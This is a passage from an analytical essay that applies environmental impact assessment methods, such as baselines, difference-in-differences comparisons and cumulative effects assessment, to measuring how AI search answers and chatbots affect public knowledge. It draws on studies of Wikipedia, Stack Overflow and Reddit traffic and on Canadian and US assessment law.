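If an AI regulator copied the majority's rule, its review of the search company would still cover what happens on the company's own page, including wrong or slanted answers and what people believe after reading them. It could leave out a rival that trains its model on text copied from those answers, because the rival's model is a separate project. A newspaper that closes after losing its readers is harder to classify. The closure is an indirect effect of the search page, but the newspaper's owner makes the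 decision, perhaps two years later, much as oil companies would decide whether to drill. The Congressional Research Service notes that the majority recognised a "gray area" for indirect effects that are distant or delayed, and told courts to defer to agencies on those effects too. Harms that occur through other people's newspapers, websites and models would therefore be the easiest to leave out, although they are a large part of the reason for a review.

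Justice Sotomayor's test could lead to a wider review. If the regulator had the legal power to refuse or change a launch to protect journalism, harm to journalism would belong in the assessment. Legislators who wanted wide reviews would have to consider what the regulator can do with the findings, as well as which topics to list.

The ruling limits only what courts can demand, so an agency may still choose to look further. Behimer and Courchesne object that the justices extended a principle about predictions at the frontiers of science to more ordinary judgements. Their objection would help little in a dispute over AI, because forecasts of how assistants will change public knowledge are about as close to those frontiers as any forecasts.

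### Alternatives, including not launching

The EU directive requires developers to describe the "reasonable alternatives studied by the developer" and give the main reasons for their choice, so a developer that studied few alternatives has little to describe. The developer should also outline, where appropriate, what would happen without the project. Under guidance from February 2025, US agencies were to consider taking no action only if that alternative is "feasible", according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

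The search company could leave its page alone, show AI answers only to people who ask for them, or leave them off news and health questions. It could also put the links first, or start in one country and wait. An assessor would fill in a grid for each option, following Leopold and colleagues, and compare the same boxes across the grids. For example, an opt-in button might cut the magnitude of the effect on reference works from 8 to 2, while the importance stays at 7. Not launching wouldn't protect newspapers completely, since some users would take their questions to a rival's chatbot, but the company should still have to explain why it rejected that option.

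A project's stated purpose largely determines which alternatives look reasonable, as it did when BC Hydro compared only dams. WilmerHale describes a recent Alaskan case in which a court ruled against the US Forest Service for building assumptions about growth into a project's purpose, which in effect decided the outcome in advance. If the search company's purpose is "to show AI answers by default", only its own plan qualifies, but if the purpose is "to help people find accurate information quickly", better ranking of ordinary links is a serious alternative.

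### Can a proponent define the harm away?

A proponent that controls all these choices can exclude a harm from the assessment before anyone measures it. The search company could choose user satisfaction and factual accuracy as its valued components, examine only its own page, and truthfully report that it had found nothing serious. The EU directive makes this possible because the developer prepares the report, and the authority gives an opinion on its scope only if the developer asks for one or the member state requires it.

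The shotgun statements show why an assessment's scope has to be narrowed, but it is dangerous to let the interested party do this alone and out of sight. Assessment law has some remedies. In the United States, an agency that prepares a full impact statement must invite public comment on its scope. People who know about harms that the proponent has missed or would rather not mention can then raise them, though the agency doesn't have to do as they ask. Deciding who gets heard is also difficult.

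The EU's scoping opinion has more force. The authority consults the developer and other public bodies before giving its opinion, and the developer must base its report on that opinion. The authority can still ask for more information later. But an authority can only set good terms if it understands the subject. An AI regulator might not know which user data a company keeps, and so might not ask for the evidence that matters.

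Beanlands and Duinker recommend that outside scientists review the study's design at the start, because criticism of a finished study may come too late to affect the decision. Early review would suit a company with a four-month timetable, as long as the company didn't pick the reviewers itself.

Courts are a weaker safeguard than they used to be. The American College of Environmental Lawyers quotes a 2025 pipeline ruling in which an appeals court declared the era of "searching" review over. Judges still intervene when an agency goes too far, as in the Alaskan case. WilmerHale also reports that a court in Washington State threw out a Forest Service analysis because its maps and plans were too vague for the public to comment on properly.

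Another safeguard could come from screening, where an EU authority that decides against an assessment must publish its reasons. The search company could likewise be required to publish its reasons for each effect it leaves out of its study. A newspaper publisher could then see that local reporting was missing and object in the first few weeks, while there was still time to count the clicks.

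## What would a change in public knowledge be measured against?

Suppose clicks from a search page to local newspapers fall by a tenth in the six months after AI answers go live. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway. Readers may have been moving to video apps for years, the launch may have come just before the summer holidays, or a rival's chatbot may have improved in the same month. To measure the effect of the AI answers, an assessor has to estimate how many clicks there would have been without them.

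### Choosing a baseline

In an environmental baseline, the trend matters as much as the level. If a fish population is already shrinking by 5 percent a year, an assessor who assumes it would have stayed steady without a new dam will blame the dam for losses it didn't cause.

A baseline set late in a long decline leaves out the earlier losses. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly named this problem the shifting baseline syndrome in 1995. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, and so measured new losses against a sea that people had already depleted. BC Hydro's 2012 baseline for the Site C dam has the same weakness, because earlier dams had by then flooded much of the valley.

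Public knowledge has few baselines. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on how generative AI might harm the information environment. Only nine claimed to measure an impact, and all nine were one-off studies of limited topics. Lai and colleagues expect fraud to be among the easier harms to track, because people were already recording and analysing online scams before generative AI. Disinformation campaigns are harder to track, because the existing records are mostly unsystematic case studies and nobody knows what the usual volume was.

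Some questions need two baselines. Lai and colleagues discuss the fear that AI will fill journals with invented research and erode trust in science. An assessor would need to know how common unreliable articles were beforehand, perhaps from retraction databases and from editors and reviewers who rejected papers. The assessor would also need repeated surveys of how much people trust scientific articles. Neither measure can replace the other, because bad articles could multiply without the public noticing, and trust could fall for some other reason.

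Even a simple count can change when the counting method improves. Gulf News' *From clicks to chat* reports that an apparent surge of Wikipedia readers from Brazil in mid-2025 was largely automated traffic. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that human visits had fallen by 8 percent in a year only after it tightened its rules for spotting bots. An assessor who improves a count in this way has to recount the earlier period too, because otherwise bots would still inflate the old figures and make the fall look larger than it was.

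### The before-after-control-impact design

Ecologists deal with background trends by also measuring a similar place that the project doesn't affect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mercury in the fish of a new reservoir rises from 0.10 to 0.30 milligrams per kilogram in five years. In a similar lake nearby it rises from 0.10 to 0.14. Something other than the dam, such as pollution from distant power stations, has probably added 0.04 in both places, so the estimate of the dam's effect is 0.20 minus 0.04, or 0.16. This is the before-after-control-impact design, and its formula is:

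Effect = (affected site after − affected site before) − (control site after − control site before)

Measuring both sites beforehand accounts for any differences that already existed between them, and measuring the control accounts for anything that changed at both. The design can't account for something else that changed at only one site, such as a factory opening beside the lake, so researchers have to assume that the two sites would have changed in parallel without the dam. They can't observe this, but they can check whether the sites changed in parallel before the project and assume they would have continued to. Ecologists also prefer several control sites to one, because any two lakes may diverge by chance.

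Economists call the same arithmetic difference-in-differences. Most of the research on what AI has done to online sources relies on it.

### Google's AI Overviews and Wikipedia

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries above the search links, to all US users by default. It did not do so in EU countries until early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this gap to estimate how much search traffic Wikipedia lost to the summaries. They compared English Wikipedia, which gets about 40 percent of its traffic from the United States, with German Wikipedia, which gets about 77 percent of its traffic from Germany and served as the control. They matched 499,927 articles that exist in both languages and counted monthly visits from search engines before the US launch (December 2023 to April 2024) and after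 it (May to December 2024).

Mean monthly search visits per English Wikipedia article fell 15.7 percent, from 4,222.13 to 3,559.10. Visits to the matching German articles fell 10.8 percent, from 624.45 to 556.75, although Google wasn't yet showing AI Overviews by default in Germany. If the English articles had declined at the German rate, they would have averaged about 3,764 visits a month. The actual figure is 5.45 percent lower, a loss of about 205 visits per article per month that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan attribute to AI Overviews. They estimate the total loss for English Wikipedia at roughly 100 million visits a month.

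The comparison uses percentages because the two editions differ so much in size. If an assessor put the raw visit numbers into the formula, the English loss of 663 visits minus the German loss of 68 would leave 595, or 14 percent of the original English traffic. That assumes an English article with more than 4,000 visits would otherwise have lost only as many as a German article with 624. It is more reasonable to expect similar percentage falls. The formula still works if the assessor takes logarithms before subtracting, since subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing the original numbers.

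This choice has already changed the published answer. An earlier version of the paper estimated the loss at about 15 percent, a figure that Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) still cite in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*. That version counted daily page views, used Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedia as controls, and compared absolute numbers in its main calculation. When Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan applied a model that compared proportions to the same data, the estimated loss fell to 3.5 percent. With another model, which used logarithms and gave more weight to popular articles, it was 8.1 percent.

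The choice of control matters as much:

| Control edition and end of study | Change in English visits | Change in control visits | Loss attributed to AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, December 2024 | −15.7% | −10.8% | 5.45% |
| French, December 2024 | −15.8% | −11.5% | 4.82% |
| Japanese, July 2024 | −15.2% | +1.5% | 16.53% |

English visits fell by nearly the same percentage in all three comparisons, but the estimated loss is about three times as large with the Japanese control. The Japanese comparison stops in July because Google launched AI Overviews in Japan in August. It therefore compares December to April with May to July, and seasonal changes cancel out only if Japanese and English-language readers have the same busy and quiet months. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan prefer the European editions, partly because earlier research found that people in the United States, Germany and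 France look for information online in similar ways. That is a good reason, but a proponent free to choose its own control could pick the one with the most convenient result.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also tested the assumption of parallel movement. English traffic showed no steady drift away from German or French traffic in the five months before the launch, and when they pretended the launch had happened in March 2024, they found no significant loss. The German comparison still shows a loss if hidden drift from one month to the next is no more than 40 percent of the largest monthly movement they saw before the launch. Beyond that, they can't rule out that there was no loss. They call this considerable robustness, but five months is a short record for judging how much traffic to two encyclopedias normally drifts apart.

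The study's 5.45 percent figure also understates the effect of seeing a summary, because most readers of English Wikipedia are outside the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches. In a two-week field experiment with 1,000 users by Agarwal and Sen, AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary links by 38 percent, according to Zhang and colleagues. An assessor would want a figure like 38 percent to understand how a summary affects one search, and a figure like 5 percent to understand how a launch affects a source.

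Neither figure measures knowledge. A reader who wanted the date of a battle and found the right one in the summary has learned as much as someone who clicked through to Wikipedia. Any harm to public knowledge would come later, if fewer visitors lead to fewer new editors.

### The dispute over ChatGPT

ChatGPT is harder to study because OpenAI released it almost everywhere on the same day, 30 November 2022. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, measured its effect on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They compared it with four forums that they expected ChatGPT to affect less. Two were programming forums for Russia and China, where OpenAI didn't offer the service. The other two were for mathematics, and the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at advanced mathematics. Relative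 to these forums, posting on Stack Overflow was down 25 percent after six months and 15 percent on average over the period.

Some people in Russia and China reached ChatGPT anyway, through virtual private networks, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat 25 percent as a lower bound. That follows if this access is the only flaw in the controls. But their "before" period began in January 2022 and includes the first months of the full-scale war in Ukraine, which could have changed how much Russian programmers posted.

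Stack Overflow was declining long before ChatGPT, from about 110,000 posts a week in 2016 to about 60,000 in 2022. It then fell to about 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release. At the earlier pace, that drop would have taken two or three years, so the existing decline is unlikely to explain most of it.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, also estimate a large fall. They find that ChatGPT reduced the number of questions on Stack Overflow by 14 percent on average, and by 28 percent by May 2023. They think the simpler and weaker questions were the most likely to disappear, because the remaining ones were better on average. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in votes on posts, so the two teams agree about the size of the decline but not about which kinds of questions disappeared. If most of the lost questions were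 easy ones that Stack Overflow had already answered many times, the loss to public knowledge is smaller than the percentages suggest.

A total can also hide a change in who contributes. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) sorted Stack Overflow's users by what they had done in the year before ChatGPT. After its release, people who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and answered more, but askers accepted their answers less often than before. People who had mostly answered questions wrote fewer answers. The study had no outside control group and compared each group with a projection of its own earlier trend, so the results include the effects of anything else that changed on Stack Overflow that winter.

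The largest challenge to this picture of decline comes from a study of Reddit, a discussion site organized into communities by topic. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 communities that give practical advice on subjects such as law, tax and computer repair with 90 hobby communities of similar size. Hobby communities are a useful comparison because a chatbot is a poor substitute for a forum where people share photographs of their knitting, whereas it can answer a tax question. Ibrahim and Zaki counted posts from December 2021 to May 2022 and in the same months a year later, to cancel out seasonal swings. Relative to the hobby communities, posting in the advice communities rose by 5.1 percent.

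The 95 percent confidence interval around that estimate runs from a fall of 3.4 percent to a rise of about 14 percent. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore rule out any decline above 3.4 percent, including the 8.3 percent decline that Gao and Hahn found by comparing 17 Reddit advice communities with the same communities a year earlier. Ibrahim and Zaki's result doesn't refute the Stack Overflow studies, since the sites differ. Stack Overflow has stricter rules about what people may post, so someone with a borderline question may go to a chatbot instead.

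The number of posts could stay stable while human posting fell if AI-written posts replaced human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki ran software that detects AI-written text on 274,411 posts from 2021–22 and 2024–25. They estimate that the AI-written share rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. The difference would have had to be about 5.1 points to hide an 8.3 percent fall in human posting. For three of the four language models they used to calibrate the software, the likely range extends slightly above 5.1 points, so a hidden fall of that size is unlikely but possible.

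Six months is also early. A UCLA Anderson Review article about a study of web traffic suggests that Stack Overflow and the homework-help company Chegg suffered first because their users, programmers and students, took up chatbots soonest. At other websites, the people who switched were at first too few and scattered for the change to be noticeable. Ibrahim and Zaki also looked at a later period, January 2024 to November 2025, and found 24 percent more posts in advice communities relative to the controls. But Google made a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and launched AI Overviews three months later, and either could have changed how many people found Reddit through search. Ibrahim and Zaki don't attribute the increase to ChatGPT.

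### How drift can look like an effect

Ibrahim and Zaki's most useful contribution to assessment is a check on their own method. They repeated the whole calculation at 66 earlier dates, as if ChatGPT had come out on each of them. ChatGPT had no effect at those placebo dates, so any effect they measured came from communities that were already drifting apart.

Six communities for idle curiosity, including one where people ask for simple explanations and another where they try to identify mysterious objects, show why this matters. After ChatGPT's release, posting in these communities fell by 18.3 percent relative to the hobby communities, and the probability of seeing so large a gap by chance was 0.002. But the same communities had lost ground at all 66 placebo dates, by an average of 18 percent a year, so whatever was driving people away had started years before ChatGPT. Without the placebo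 dates, a researcher could plausibly have attributed the drop to ChatGPT, because chatbots are good at answering these kinds of questions.

The low probability only shows that the gap is too large to be random variation between communities. It doesn't rule out a steady decline as the cause. Emotional support communities were meanwhile growing by about 11 percent a year relative to the hobby groups. Anyone who used them as the control for the curiosity communities could have found a gap of about 26 percent after a year in which nothing happened.

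For the advice communities, the placebo estimates averaged close to zero, which suggests that hobby communities are a fair control for them. But the estimates at individual dates ranged from a fall of about 12 percent to a rise of about 10 percent. Communities grow and shrink for their own reasons, and with only 26 of them, these changes don't cancel out completely.

This is why Ibrahim and Zaki say their design can reliably detect only declines of about 14 percent. By "reliably" they mean it would find a real decline of that size at least 80 percent of the time and raise a false alarm no more than 5 percent of the time when nothing had happened. An effect has to be about 2.8 times as large as the typical error in the estimate to meet both conditions. That error was about 5 percent across five well-separated placebo dates, which gives the 14 percent figure. Adding more communities would help,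 but adding more months of data wouldn't, because communities drift further apart over time.

A study that can reliably detect only a 14 percent decline can still rule out one of 4 percent, because the 14 percent describes the design before anyone sees the result, whereas the 3.4 percent depends on the result itself. Ibrahim and Zaki's estimate happened to be above zero, which pulled the whole range upwards. If it had been minus 5 percent, the range would have run from a fall of roughly 13 percent to a rise of about 3 percent, and they could have excluded neither the 8.3 percent decline nor zero.

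A company that reports "no significant effect on publishers" should have to state the smallest effect its study could have detected. A study using Ibrahim and Zaki's design would miss a real fall of 8 percent more than half the time, and a fall of that size might put a local newspaper out of business.

### A gain on Reddit

AI answers may also send people to a source. Zhang and colleagues studied Reddit after Google introduced AI Overviews. Google lists both ordinary and adult communities among its search links but doesn't let AI Overviews cite the adult ones, so the researchers used the adult communities as a control. The summaries reached six more countries on 15 August 2024. Daily comments in ordinary communities rose by 12.0 percent relative to adult communities between the months before that date and the following year. The number of new posts didn't clearly change.

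The gain was more than twice as large in communities built on personal experience as in those built on facts. Zhang and colleagues argue that a summary can be enough for readers who want a fact, but a summary of what it is like to live in Paris mostly advertises the full discussion. Consistent with this explanation, the extra gain in comments for experience-based communities disappeared after August 2025, when Google extended AI Mode, which lets users ask follow-up questions on the search page, to most of Reddit's audience.

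The size of the effect again depends on the scale. Ordinary communities went from 105.4 to 114.5 comments a day, and adult ones fell from 32.3 to 28.8. The difference between these changes is 12.6 comments a day, which gives the published 12 percent. Comparing the proportional changes, a rise of 8.7 percent and a fall of 10.7 percent, gives about 22 percent. On either scale, part of the apparent gain comes from the decline in adult communities, many of which exist to share images and may have been losing comments for unrelated reasons. The "before" period also includes three months in which US users already had the summaries. Zhang and colleagues found that the two groups moved in parallel before August 2024, but Ibrahim and Zaki's tests with placebo dates show that types of Reddit community can diverge by more than 12 percent in an ordinary year.

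### No untouched place and no untouched past

An ecologist who needs a control for a dammed river can usually find a river without a dam. The studies of AI had to use whatever a company had left out, such as a country it couldn't serve, a subject its model was bad at, or a type of page it wouldn't cite. These gaps close quickly. Today's models are good at mathematics, so mathematics forums are no longer a suitable control, and the Japanese comparison lasted three months before Google launched there too. Once a feature is available everywhere, researchers can use this design only if the company withdraws the feature somewhere. This happened with an earlier service, Google News, which closed in Spain in December 2014. Zhang and colleagues report an estimate that news reading there fell by roughly 20 percent.

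The effects being measured can also reach the controls. A German student may read English Wikipedia, and an English-speaking newspaper reader in a country without the feature may read an article whose author relied on it. If the control site suffers some of the same harm, subtracting its change understates the harm.

More than a third of the people in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey had used generative AI to get information in the past week, so an assessor who measures what people know this winter will be measuring a public that already asks chatbots. A baseline from the month before a launch is right for judging what that launch adds. To judge how far AI has already changed public knowledge, the assessor would need figures from before November 2022. Archives hold records of visits and posts from that time, although the counting rules may have changed. Records of what people believed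 are much rarer.

If each company used only the latest baseline, every launch could look harmless while the total loss of public knowledge kept growing, as can happen with fish stocks. An assessment should therefore report the change against both the latest baseline and the older one, where the older one exists. Adding up the effects of several companies' products is a further problem.

### Launching country by country

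The invented search company could create the control that most researchers lack by launching in the five countries at different times. It could turn on AI answers in one country after its four months of preparation, then in another every two months, so the last would get the feature eight months after the first. Each country would be a control until it got the feature.

Suppose that in the first country, clicks from the search page to local news fall 17.5 percent, from 80 to 66 per 1,000 searches. In the four waiting countries they fall 8 percent, from 75 to 69. If clicks in the first country had also fallen 8 percent, there would be about 74 per 1,000 searches. The actual figure of 66 is about 10 percent lower, which is the estimated loss from AI answers. Newspapers could fairly say that the answers had more than doubled the loss, though the company would be right that news was losing readers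 anyway.

The company should choose the launch order at random. If it started where it expected the least trouble, or where news traffic was already falling fastest, that country's existing drift would distort the result. Launching in sequence also gives stronger evidence than a single split. If the company compared two randomly chosen countries with the other three, there would be only ten possible pairs, so the chosen pair would show the largest fall one time in ten even if AI answers had no effect. Five countries can launch in 120 orders, which makes a misleading coincidence much less likely. Countries that share a language should launch together, because their readers use the same newspapers and reference sites.

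The company could do much of the work before the launch. It presumably has several years of click records for each country, so it could pretend to launch on dozens of past dates, as Ibrahim and Zaki did, and see how large an "effect" it finds when there was none. If those false effects are typically about 5 percent, the assessor will know in advance that the country comparison will miss most real losses below 14 percent.

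To catch smaller losses, the company could also keep the old page for a random 1 percent of users in every country. With 40 million users that is 400,000 people, enough to measure the change in clicks precisely. But a random group can't show the effect on newspapers, because the people in it read the same papers as everyone else, and those papers will have lost clicks from the other 99 percent. Only the comparison between countries can show whether newsrooms shrink, and eight months may be too short to see it.

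Google has shown AI Overviews in the EU since early 2025, so some of the company's users will have seen AI answers elsewhere and may already have stopped clicking on links. A small measured effect could mean that the company's feature is harmless, or that most of the change had already happened. The assessor should therefore also ask for click records from before 2025.

Click records will still exist after the launch, but nobody can go back and ask people what they believed before it. If accurate beliefs about vaccines are one of the valued components, the company needs to survey people in all five countries during the four months it has left, then ask the same questions after each launch.

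## How are many small effects counted together?

The studies of Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and Reddit each try to isolate the effect of one product. But a local newspaper loses readers to all the products at once and has to pay its reporters from the revenue that remains. Environmental assessors face the same problem when several mines, a town and a power station share a river. Cumulative effects assessment is the attempt to predict the combined result of a project and all other past, present and expected pressures on the same thing.

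The former US federal definition, which the Bureau of Land Management quotes in one of its reviews, included "individually minor but collectively significant actions". A US court opinion published by FindLaw explains that without a rule for counting these actions together, an agency could take many small actions, each too minor to need a full review, and do substantial damage overall. The opinion calls this "the tyranny of small decisions", a phrase it takes from a 2002 case.

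### A stream and a newsroom

*The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (Duinker and Greig, 2006) describes a hypothetical stream where fish are unharmed as long as 30 percent of the water remains in dry periods. One project would take 40 percent of the flow and another would take 35 percent. Either alone would leave enough water for the fish, but together they would take 75 percent, with devastating results. An assessor who stops after finding that each project is harmless by itself will miss the combined harm.

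The stream has a threshold, in the ecologist's sense of a level of pressure beyond which a system changes sharply and may not recover. (The size thresholds that regulators use in screening are only administrative cut-offs.)

The same thing could happen to a newsroom. The numbers in this example are invented. A local newspaper in one of the search company's five countries can lose up to a quarter of its visits and get by, by shrinking its sports pages and no longer paying for travel. If it loses more, it has to lay off the reporter who covers the council and the courts. Readers who paid for that reporting then cancel, and the paper's income falls again.

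Four AI products reach the paper's readers within two years. The paper loses 9 percent of its visits to a larger rival's search summaries, 8 percent to a popular chatbot, and 8 percent to a phone maker's daily news digest. It loses another 4 percent to the search company's AI answers, which cut clicks from the search page by a tenth. That page supplies 40 percent of the paper's visits. The paper could survive any one of these losses. If they simply add up, it loses 29 percent of its visits and lets the reporter go.

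A study as sensitive as Ibrahim and Zaki's research on Reddit would be more likely than not to miss each loss, so all four companies could honestly report "no significant effect" on a paper that had stopped covering the council. Without the smallest loss, which came from the search company's answers, the total would be 25 percent and the paper would keep its reporter.

Adding the losses may also be wrong. If each product drew away its share of whichever readers remained, the total would be about 26 percent. If all four appealed to the same impatient readers, it could be as low as 9 percent. Nobody could tell which is true from the four separate results. Duinker and Greig make a similar point about a river where a power plant sucks in fish and warms the water, a polluter operates upstream and anglers fish every weekend. These pressures affect the fish at the same time, so it makes no sense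 to study each one alone and then add up the results.

### Why assessors do it badly

By 2006, Peter Duinker, who had helped write the 1983 Canadian framework on valued components, and Lorne Greig, a consultant, had concluded that cumulative effects assessment as practised in Canada did more harm than good, because it let people believe that somebody was managing the total effects. Their argument rests on about two decades of work in the field. They did not formally review documents or cases, which they say is a key reason they give few examples of bad practice. They do cite a formal review of 12 Canadian assessments that also found poor scoping and weak analysis and follow-up.

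Duinker and Greig identify six problems with how cumulative effects are assessed. The most basic is that the law makes this work part of the assessment of a single project. To find out whether a moose population will last, someone has to study logging, hunting and everything else that affects moose, but the logging company's assessor wants to know only what the logging will do.

Proponents also want approval at the lowest cost. They can reasonably object to paying to study somebody else's future mine, so they do the minimum.

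Assessors also lack knowledge about thresholds. Finding one can take years of research across a whole region, which no single project will pay for, so assessors may assume that there isn't one or that harm rises in a straight line. Some consult the public instead, which can work for a cultural value but can't establish how much water a fish needs. Duinker and Greig quote the researcher Robert Ziemer's warning that the "threshold" is often just the point at which the public becomes alarmed enough to demand action.

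Many impact statements cover the project's own effects first and add a token chapter on cumulative effects at the end. This can lead to the mistake in the stream example, because a project with no significant effect of its own seems to add nothing to the total. Duinker and Greig think that nearly all effects are cumulative and that the whole statement should therefore treat them that way.

Duinker and Greig also blame a lack of skill. They write that cumulative effects remain a mystery to most practitioners, who cannot build a quantitative model of how several activities affect one valued component. Academics had tried to help by sorting cumulative effects into types, such as additive and synergistic. Duinker and Greig had made such a list themselves, but came to think these lists did little good.

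The last problem is accounting for future development. Assessors tend to look only a few years ahead and settle on a single "most likely" course. Rival companies also often keep their plans confidential. At the Cheviot mine in Alberta, assessors could not get other developers' plans and did not want to invent them, so they could not do the analysis properly. Duinker and Greig would require companies to share relevant plans, and would have assessors write several different scenarios.

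These problems would all carry over to AI products, and the last would probably be worse. A mining company has to apply for permits long before it digs, which gives its rivals and the public some warning, but a search company can keep a new default secret until the day it appears.

### Has practice improved?

US officials had noticed the weakness early. In 1997 the Council on Environmental Quality's *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* reported that agencies had developed their own methods "with mixed results", and offered them a common method.

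Two decades later, specialists were still arguing about what a cumulative effect was. *Trends, Issues and Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment* (Blakley and Russell, 2019) reviewed 171 academic papers from 2008 to 2018. The most frequent complaint was that people used the term without defining it properly. In Germany, for example, consultants used several terms interchangeably and were unsure which methods to apply. Data on whole regions often didn't exist, or companies owned it and wouldn't share it. Blakley and Russell saw signs of more inventive work where governments assessed a region or a plan. Their review covers only academic papers in English, and they note that much good practical work never reaches the journals, so the review may make practice look somewhat worse than it is.

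More recent studies of particular places and industries are also discouraging. Taylor and Mackay (2025), in *Cumulative Effects, their Causal Pathways and Social Impact Assessment*, examined thirty years of expanding irrigation in New Zealand and concluded that the assessment of cumulative effects there was poorly developed, although the law requires it. *Safeguarding marine protected areas from cumulative effects* found that most management plans for such areas mention cumulative effects once or not at all. The share that never mention them fell between 1980 and 2019, which suggests that awareness has grown, but the plans that did mention them often proposed no further assessment.

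Industries can also grow faster than the research on them. This has happened with offshore wind, and AI products have spread much faster than wind farms. According to *Mapping the Evidence for Cumulative Adverse Effects of Offshore Wind Installations*, the world had 68 gigawatts of offshore wind power in 2023 and another 454 in planning, while the combined effect on bird populations remained uncertain. Researchers had proposed frameworks for measuring that effect, but nobody had checked whether there was enough evidence to use them.

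### Assessing a whole region

Duinker and Greig's remedy, a form of strategic assessment, was to take most of the job away from proponents. Governments would assess whole regions with natural boundaries, such as the land that drains into one river, and consider all the expected development there together. They would record how much total pressure they assumed each valued component could bear, and keep monitoring. Large projects would be compared with the regional results, and companies that used those results would pay part of the cost.

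Canada has tried counting effects together through regional assessments, which a 2019 law lets the federal environment minister order. *Regional Assessments Under the Canadian Impact Assessment Act* (2025) reviews the first five years. The first assessment covered exploratory oil and gas drilling off eastern Newfoundland, where companies had been writing long, repetitive assessments for one well after another. A committee of five spent about a year on it and made 41 recommendations. The committee considered closing some areas to drilling but found no basis for doing so. In June 2020 the government issued a regulation, based partly on this work, that exempts drilling projects from federal review if they meet set conditions.

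That result met the stated aim of making reviews more efficient, but it did little about cumulative effects. The committee's instructions mentioned them only briefly. The committee did not find signs that drilling would cluster heavily in one place or period, and it noted that the right time to prevent clustering was when the regulator issued licences. However, the assessment had no established connection to licensing. Reformers had wanted the method to show total effects, but it had come to be used mainly to skip individual reviews.

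Two later assessments, both of offshore wind, did inform licensing. Their committees recommended where governments should allow development, and advised against exempting wind farms from individual review. Both committees still found cumulative effects hard to analyse, because assessing a larger area doesn't supply missing data. Governments have also been reluctant to use regional assessments. Of the ten that members of the public had requested by 2025, the minister agreed to two.

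A two-year strategic assessment of the Great Barrier Reef led to the reef's first policy on managing cumulative impacts, according to *Cumulative effects assessment under the World Heritage and Ramsar regimes*. Neither the reef policy nor the Canadian assessments show that a limit on total pressure has helped wildlife, which is the evidence that would matter most to anyone wanting to copy the idea.

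A lawsuit forced British Columbia to deal with the combined effects of development. In 2021 the provincial Supreme Court found in *Yahey v. British Columbia* that the province had breached a First Nation's treaty rights by allowing so much industrial development on the Nation's territory. Other First Nations had invoked the same treaty against the Site C dam. In *Cumulative Effects*, Brescia, Grant and Williams (2026) list what the province has done to reduce the pressure from development, including regional planning, land restoration and fees for disturbing land. They also report that the provincial energy regulator has been ordered to issue permits faster.

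### The US Interior Department drops the requirement

The United States has moved in the opposite direction. On 24 February 2026 the Department of the Interior, which manages much of the country's public land, finalised procedures it had introduced provisionally in July 2025. Seven federal agencies, including Interior, changed their rules on the same day that July, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Agencies Significantly Narrowed NEPA Requirements, Changes Effective Immediately* (2026). Interior's new procedures no longer divide effects into direct, indirect and cumulative, and its bureaus "may, but are not required to" analyse the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place.

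The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) describes this as removing the requirement to analyse cumulative impacts. In its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the Department of the Interior denies that it has changed what its bureaus must consider. It calls the old categories "artificial" and points out that they don't appear in the Act, and that even the 1978 rules were about the increment that the agency's own action contributed.

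That defence leaves out half of the 1978 definition, which required agencies to add an action's incremental effect to those of other past, present and foreseeable actions, whoever took them. Schultz (2012), in *History of the Cumulative Effects Analysis Requirement Under NEPA*, argues from the legislative record that Congress always meant agencies to consider cumulative impacts. Guidance from the Bureau of Reclamation (2026), part of Interior, also undercuts the claim that nothing has changed, because it instructs staff to drop the "outdated" terms in order to "focus and narrow" their analysis.

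Under these procedures, an official reviewing the 40 percent withdrawal from the stream does not have to consider the 35 percent project that is waiting for its own permit. Whoever reviews the later project should at least see a depleted stream in the description of current conditions. But the first company will already have its permit by then, and the only choices will be to refuse the second project or lose the fish.

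### Does public knowledge have a threshold?

Ecologists have seen populations change sharply and fail to recover. Duinker and Greig give the example of north Atlantic cod after heavy fishing. For public knowledge, the thresholds that researchers describe come mostly from mathematical models, and the results depend on the models' assumptions.

Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) assumes that AI output stays close to the most common ideas and leaves out rare ones. People in the model choose between learning from the full range of sources and using a cheaper AI version. They can notice when rare knowledge is valuable and seek it out, which slows the damage. In Peterson's standard case, a 20 percent discount on the AI version left public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as they were with no discount.

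The model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, the economists who argue that good personal advice can stop people from adding to shared knowledge, has a tipping point. If people cut back their own learning readily enough when advice improves, shared knowledge eventually disappears once the advice passes a certain level of accuracy. A safety test that rewarded assistants for accuracy alone would therefore push a society towards that threshold. The result assumes that people's effort responds strongly to better advice, and somebody would have to measure whether it does.

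Researchers who study models trained on AI output also disagree about assumptions. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on text written by its previous version. Rare material disappeared first, and by the ninth round a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

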